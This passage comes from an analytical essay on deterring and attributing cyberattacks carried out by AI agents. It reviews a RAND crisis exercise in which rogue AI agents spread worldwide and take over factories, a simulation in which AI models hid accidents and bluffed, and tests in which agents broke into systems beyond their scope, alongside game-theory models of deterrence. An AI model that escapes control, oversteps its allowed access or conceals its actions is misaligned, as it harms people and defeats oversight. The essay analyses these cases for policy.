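The participants in the die-roll experiments also acted alone, with no other person to pass the task to or to review their instructions. In a government, a minister may tell a general to put pressure on the neighbour, the general may ask the cyber unit for options, and a technician may write the agent's goal. Each of them could leave the unpleasant part to the next, so the attack might follow from a series of hints without any one person deciding on it. But a lawyer or a cautious officer might also read the goal and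 insist on limits.

The participants also did not have to worry about a rival with an intelligence service. Secrecy had a small effect in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), where people delegated 42% of decisions to AI when others could not see that they had delegated and 38% when others could. Being seen to delegate is a much milder threat than being caught ordering an attack.

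The blame experiments leave out deception. Carro and Lagnado's participants read a full account of who had done what, and the user who asked for money had no hidden wish for a robbery. The students in Zurich knew exactly which choices the first player had. A victim state knows neither who did what nor which choices the other state had, and would probably be less forgiving once it suspected that the vagueness was deliberate. The findings may predict the reactions of the public, or of allies with little at stake, better than those of the victim's government.

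### Looking beyond the order

If investigators looked only for an explicit order, they would clear the commander. They would also have to establish what he asked for, what he had been told about the agent, which limits he left out, and what had happened when the unit used similar instructions before.

A vague goal is weak evidence by itself. Many armies tell subordinates what to achieve and leave the method to them, and a goal is often the natural way to instruct an AI agent. The goal is more suspicious if the agent could hardly have achieved it inside the practice network. In that case, the commander would have to explain what he thought a successful exercise would look like.

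A limit can also be missing for innocent reasons, as was apparently the case in the tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. A removed limit is much stronger evidence of a deliberate violation. If the instructions for the unit's last thirty exercises included a line that put real ports off limits and the instructions for this one did not, investigators can ask who deleted it and why.

Replays with and without the deleted line can measure the deletion's effect. If the agent attacked the port in 30% of runs without the line and 1% of runs with it, the deletion accounted for nearly all the danger. If the rates were the same, the commander could fairly say that the line would not have helped, although he might still have been reckless to use the agent at all.

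These rates would not show that he knew about the danger, and the criminal law on commanders also depends heavily on knowledge. To establish what he knew, investigators would need the warnings he received and the results of earlier exercises. Even a warning followed by another run does not prove that he wanted an attack. OpenAI, for example, restarted its tests after its agents had broken into its own systems, but it had nothing to gain from the attack on Hugging Face.

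The commander's response to earlier incidents may reveal more. A commander who had merely underestimated the risk would probably tighten the instructions after the agent strayed, or at least ask for a report. One who praised the result, kept the same wording and moved the next exercise closer to the real port would be much harder to excuse.

People can also choose a dishonest agent instead of telling one to cheat. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, participants picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Similarly, a commander could pick the most reckless of several models and then give it entirely proper instructions. To detect this, investigators would need the results for both the chosen and rejected models, and the reasons he gave at the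 time for his choice.

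## A crisis exercise on an attack of unknown origin, and deterrence under doubt

Investigators may need months to establish what a commander asked for and what he knew, but the victim's government has to respond within days. In 2025 an American exercise explored how officials might choose a response without knowing who had attacked them. The choice of response also matters before any attack, because a government considering one can try to predict how the victim will treat a doubtful case.

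### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

RAND, an American research organisation, ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

In the first half, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives carried out the attack, are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

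In the first half, the players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Close partner |

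The United States could not mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation against a runaway agent. Waiting for better evidence was risky too, because the players feared further attacks, and that fear pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible for the attack. The players wanted to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. NATO's decision to reinforce its air defences after the drone incursion into Poland was a measure of this kind.

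The players also asked for a way to find out who owned an attacking agent and whether the attack was an accident. Knowing the owner would not have been enough to choose a response. The United States would have needed China's help to stop Chinese agents that had escaped, but asking for that help could have been disastrous if China had sent them.

The exercise did not test a false malfunction claim. No state said that the agents were its own, and in the second half the organisers told the players that the agents were out of control. If China had falsely announced that the agents had escaped from its army, the United States might have called off its mobilisation and shared details of its networks with the attacker. A guilty government can therefore hope for cooperation as well as leniency. The players wanted a back channel to China for emergencies involving rogue AI. This would be useful, but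 China could send a false claim through it as easily as a true one.

The exercise was also small. About 50 people took part, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had only one official among its 12 players. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs. A later exercise in the same series was larger, with 119 participants in ten runs, but it concerned biological threats, including the accidental release of a virus designed by AI (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

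Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had a similar problem with evidence in three exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, which the officials' own government had backed, for cyberattacks. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. A state that receives a malfunction claim would be in a worse position, because the developer might be the accused government.

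### Accidents that nobody admitted

A simulation with AI players comes closer to testing a true malfunction claim. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a player publicly declared what it intended to do and privately chose what to do. Sometimes the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that player that this was an accident.

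There were 46 accidents across 18 of the games. The simulation prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did. The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, counted how often its rival had gone further than it had said it would, and concluded that the rival was willing to break international norms to avoid looking weak.

Payne compares this to a well-known human error, explaining other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances. But the suspicion had some basis, because the models often did bluff on purpose. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, objects that the accidents always made actions more aggressive, and that each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of triggering one. Two accidents led directly to all-out nuclear war, which ended the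 game and left no time for an explanation.

The simulation illustrates a difficulty for any policy that relies on honest governments to admit accidents. A player that expects not to be believed has little reason to confess, and its silence then makes the accident look deliberate. However, the players were models rather than human leaders, and India did admit firing its missile into Pakistan.

### What the claim is worth to a guilty government

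Suppose that closing the port is worth 10 to the neighbouring government, in some common unit of cost and benefit, and that the victim's full penalty would cost it 40. The government's expected penalty is 40 multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The attack stops paying when that exceeds 10, so the break-even chance is:

gain ÷ penalty = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

Suppose the government faces a 60% chance of punishment if it attacks and flatly denies responsibility. The expected penalty is 24, which means an average loss of 14, so it leaves the port alone. If a malfunction claim cuts the chance to 20%, the expected penalty falls to 8 and the attack yields an average profit of 2. The claim only has to make the victim hold back in two thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have punished the attack.

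The victim could restore deterrence by raising the penalty above 50. But a heavier penalty makes a mistake more serious, so a careful victim would demand more proof before imposing it, which would lower the chance of punishment again. The victim could instead try to raise that chance above 25% by collecting better evidence. Or it could make the attack less useful. If backup systems kept most of the port working and cut the attacker's gain from 10 to 7, even a 20% chance of punishment would be enough to deter the attack. The measures that suited every explanation in RAND's exercise would therefore help with deterrence as well as defence.

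These numbers are invented, and no government calculates so precisely. A minister may overestimate his chances of escaping blame or care more about his own career than the national interest. The calculation also assumes that a government that does nothing wrong is never punished, which is unrealistic when attacks are hard to attribute.

### A model of deterrence with imperfect attribution

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) drops that assumption. Its model has one defender and one or more possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees evidence that may lead it to miss a real attack, perceive an attack that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker.

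The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It gains some benefit from retaliating, but suffers a loss if it hits an innocent party. If the benefit is 0.25 and the loss is 1, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure that its target is the attacker.

An attacker also compares two possibilities. It might be punished even if it does nothing, so only the extra risk that comes from attacking can deter it. It attacks if:

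gain > penalty × (chance of punishment if it attacks − chance if it does not)

Suppose the neighbour faces a 30% chance of punishment if it attacks the port and a 10% chance if it does not, perhaps because its agents sometimes stray. Attacking raises the chance by only 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 8, so the attack is still worthwhile even though 30% is above the break-even figure of 25%. Punishing innocent governments is unfair and also weakens deterrence, because a government that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by attacking.

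Attackers in the model can hide behind one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues point to the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, which Russian military hackers disrupted using North Korean internet addresses. Wolitzky says in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that if the United States always retaliates first against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity.

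The model contains no AI agents, but an accident involving one resembles a false alarm, since the victim sees evidence of an attack that nobody decided to make. Unlike a false alarm, the accident does real damage. In the model, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence, because the victim has more reason to believe that each remaining alarm reflects a real attack. Safer AI agents should therefore discourage deliberate attacks as well as prevent accidents.

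### Why better evidence can lead to more attacks

In the model, better evidence usually deters attackers, but Baliga and colleagues show that it can also encourage them. They imagine that the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. It can retaliate with confidence if it finds the code after an attack, but if the code is missing, it becomes less sure that North Korea was responsible, because a North Korean attack might have contained the code.

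The same numbers can apply to the port. Suppose the neighbour's gain from the attack is a third of the penalty, and the victim is willing to retaliate if it is at least 50% sure that somebody gave an order. At first, the victim's only evidence is a suspicious outage. Such an outage follows 75% of ordered attacks, and when nobody has ordered an attack, accidents cause one 25% of the time.

If the neighbour attacked very often, the victim would always retaliate after a suspicious outage, and attacking would stop paying. If it attacked very rarely, the victim would assume an accident and never retaliate, so attacking would pay again. The two sides settle at the attack rate that leaves the victim exactly 50% sure. If *p* is the share of opportunities in which the neighbour attacks, then:

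0.75 × *p* = 0.25 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/4

Now the victim learns to intercept orders, and everybody knows it. It catches the order in a quarter of attacks. Another half of attacks produce a suspicious outage and no intercepted order, and the remaining quarter leave no useful evidence, as before. The balance for suspicious outages without an intercepted order becomes:

0.5 × *p* = 0.25 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/3

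| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after an intercepted order | Not possible | Always |
| Retaliation after a suspicious outage alone | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| Share of opportunities in which the neighbour attacks | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A victim with strictly better evidence can suffer more attacks. Baliga explains in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that a defender with better means of identification may retaliate less on average, because it hesitates more whenever they find nothing.

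Methods for exposing disguised decisions could have this side effect. If inspectors become known for finding written orders, a government that gave its order aloud will have a better excuse. The effect depends on the attacker knowing about the new method. Baliga and colleagues note that an improvement the attackers don't know about can only help the defender. The effect also depends on what the method finds, because one that confirmed true accidents would reduce false alarms, which always improves deterrence in the model. A victim may therefore gain more from being able to clear innocent governments than from catching a few more guilty ones.

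### Deciding on a response in advance

A victim can do better by committing itself to a policy before an attack, when it can choose the responses that would best discourage one. After an attack, it is tempted to respond to whatever evidence it has.

Baliga and colleagues give an example in which the defender may see strong evidence, which is three times as likely after an attack as without one, or weak evidence, which is equally likely either way. A defender that decides after seeing the evidence retaliates half the time in both cases. The defender does best if it commits in advance to ignore weak evidence and to retaliate more often after strong evidence.

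| | Deciding afterwards | Committing in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after strong evidence | 50% | 75% |
| Retaliation after weak evidence | 50% | Never |
| Chance of punishment after attacking | 42% | 38% |
| Chance of punishment without attacking | 25% | 13% |
| Extra risk from attacking | 17 points | 25 points |

The committed defender punishes guilty parties slightly less often but deters better because it spares many more innocent ones. For malfunction claims, this favours ignoring evidence that an accident would produce as often as a deliberate violation, such as full automation or a refusal to publish secret logs. It also favours promising a severe response to an intercepted order.

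*The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a general-audience article by Baliga and colleagues, advises the United States to retaliate aggressively when it has the right information and to accept that it cannot answer every cyberattack. An elected government may find this advice hard to follow. If 26 people had died in Los Angeles, a president who said the evidence was too weak to act on would face great pressure to change his mind.

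Vagueness may also have some value. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) find that a defender that can signal its ability to retaliate can sometimes do better by making those signals noisy. But their result concerns how strong the defender appears, and a victim could be vague about its strength while being clear about which evidence it will act on.

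### Four policies

A victim could punish only proven intent, punish every crossing alike, scale the penalty to fault, or count a refusal to open records against the accused. The table compares these four policies with the same gain of 10 and full penalty of 40 as before. A government that flatly denies the attack has a 60% chance of suffering the full penalty. If it instead claims a malfunction, the victim can prove an order in 20% of the cases where one was given, and never in cases where none was.

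The third policy adds a penalty of 5 for a crossing when the victim can prove neither an order nor serious fault. The fourth adds a penalty of 15 if the government refuses an inspection and the victim cannot prove an order. The inspection would raise the chance of proving a secret order from 20% to 50%. Each government chooses the response that minimizes its losses.

| Policy | Expected cost if the government ordered the attack | Expected cost if its agent strayed |
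|---|---|---|
| Punish only proven intent | 8 | 0 |
| Punish every crossing alike | 24 | 24 |
| Scale the penalty to fault | 12 | 5 |
| Count refusal against the accused | 20 | 0 if it opens its records, 15 if it refuses |

If accidents are rare, a figure above 10 in the middle column is enough to deter an ordered attack.

**Punishing only proven intent** is the best policy when the penalty is military force and a mistake could start a war. It protects innocent governments and encourages them to admit accidents quickly, so the victim has a chance to stop the agent. But it fails to deter the attack in the example, and it rewards governments for hiding evidence. If a government cut the chance of proof to 5% by giving orders aloud and keeping few records, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to deter the attack.

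**Punishing every crossing alike** removes the need to prove intent. The victim has to show only whose agent did the damage, and a government can avoid punishment only by keeping its agents under control. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) makes a related case for holding nations responsible for major cyberattacks launched from their territory or by their citizens. He argues that knowing whom to blame can matter more to policymakers than knowing who carried out the attack.

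The burden falls on governments that have had an honest accident, and it discourages them from admitting what happened. In the example, admitting the attack always brings a penalty of 40, while denying it brings an average penalty of 24, so innocent and guilty governments both deny it. The victim then loses some of its best evidence. Malik and colleagues cite the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, which says that tracing an operation to government computers is usually not enough to attribute it to that state. An admission would supply the missing evidence. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it by email, and a government facing the full penalty for sending the same email might well have kept quiet.

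A third country could also exploit the policy by hijacking an agent to provoke a conflict. Baliga and colleagues criticise a similar proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory. They warn that as such a policy deters real attacks, false alarms make up a growing share of the remaining incidents, so a growing share of the retaliation hits innocent parties.

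**Scaling the penalty to fault** requires the victim to distinguish between an order, a knowingly tolerated risk, carelessness and an honest accident. Healey proposes a similar scale for cyberattacks. According to TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012), it runs from attacks that a state prohibits to attacks that it has integrated into its own operations. The policy works best when the victim has good evidence about precautions but not about orders, as NATO did when it called Russia's drone flights reckless.

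It can deter even if most orders go unproven, provided that accidents are not free. If *q* is the chance of proving an order, the charge for an unproven one must exceed:

(10 − 40 × *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

The charge must be above 2.5 if the chance of proof is 20%, and above 6.7 if it is 10%. If the victim can never prove an order, it must take away the attacker's whole gain of 10 every time, including after real accidents.

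The smaller charge can also lead the victim to punish too lightly. Baliga and colleagues found that giving a defender a harsher way to retaliate always improves deterrence in their model, while adding a milder one can weaken it. Suppose a victim with no milder option would impose the full penalty of 40 in 30% of ordered attacks, for an expected penalty of 12. If it could also impose a charge of 5, it might reserve the full penalty for the clearest 10% of cases and apply the charge to the rest. The expected penalty would fall to 8.5, and the attack would become worthwhile. The victim could avoid this by announcing in advance what evidence would rule out the smaller charge.

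A guilty government will admit to whichever fault carries the lightest penalty. Malik and colleagues' framework offers some protection, since proving whose system attacked does not prove who commanded it. A victim could accept a government's admission that the system was its own and keep investigating who commanded it. But if carelessness carries a much heavier penalty than an honest accident, a merely careless government has a reason to hide its safety records, so the policy may need to reduce the penalty for governments that disclose them promptly.

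**Counting refusal against the accused** is attractive because the accused usually holds the best evidence. Deeks reasons similarly in proposing that a state should have to prove its own mistake was honest. If opening the records had no downside, every innocent government would do it, and only guilty ones would refuse. The penalty for refusing could be smaller than the full penalty. Even if the victim could never prove an order, a penalty for refusing that exceeded the attacker's gain of 10 would deter a government that planned to attack and then refuse.

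But an innocent government may have good reasons not to open its records. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) discusses Saddam Hussein, who no longer had weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s but wanted to leave some doubt, because he thought proof of his weakness would encourage his enemies to attack. In the paper's model, a weak state refuses inspections so that a stronger one cannot be sure it is unarmed. A cyber unit with few useful hacking methods might likewise prefer its rivals to overestimate it.

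Forcing such a state to open up can backfire. In the model, a weak state gets some protection from others' doubt about its weapons, so it may not acquire real ones. Inspections that are certain to reveal its weakness remove that protection and give it more reason to arm. A victim that insisted on seeing every cyber unit's records might therefore encourage some of its neighbours to build more dangerous agents.

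The policy would be fairer if the accused could show its records without making them public. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) points to international criminal tribunals, which can examine sensitive material in closed session. But even with closed sessions and records sealed in advance, an innocent government whose secrets were worth 20 to it would rather accept the charge of 15 than open its records. The victim should therefore treat refusal as a reason to increase the charge, but not as proof that the accused ordered the attack.

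The victim also has secret evidence. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* argues that any standard for attributing attacks should exclude accusations based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. Under that rule, Poland could not use its secret file on the drones to justify penalising Russia unless it first let Russia challenge the file's contents.
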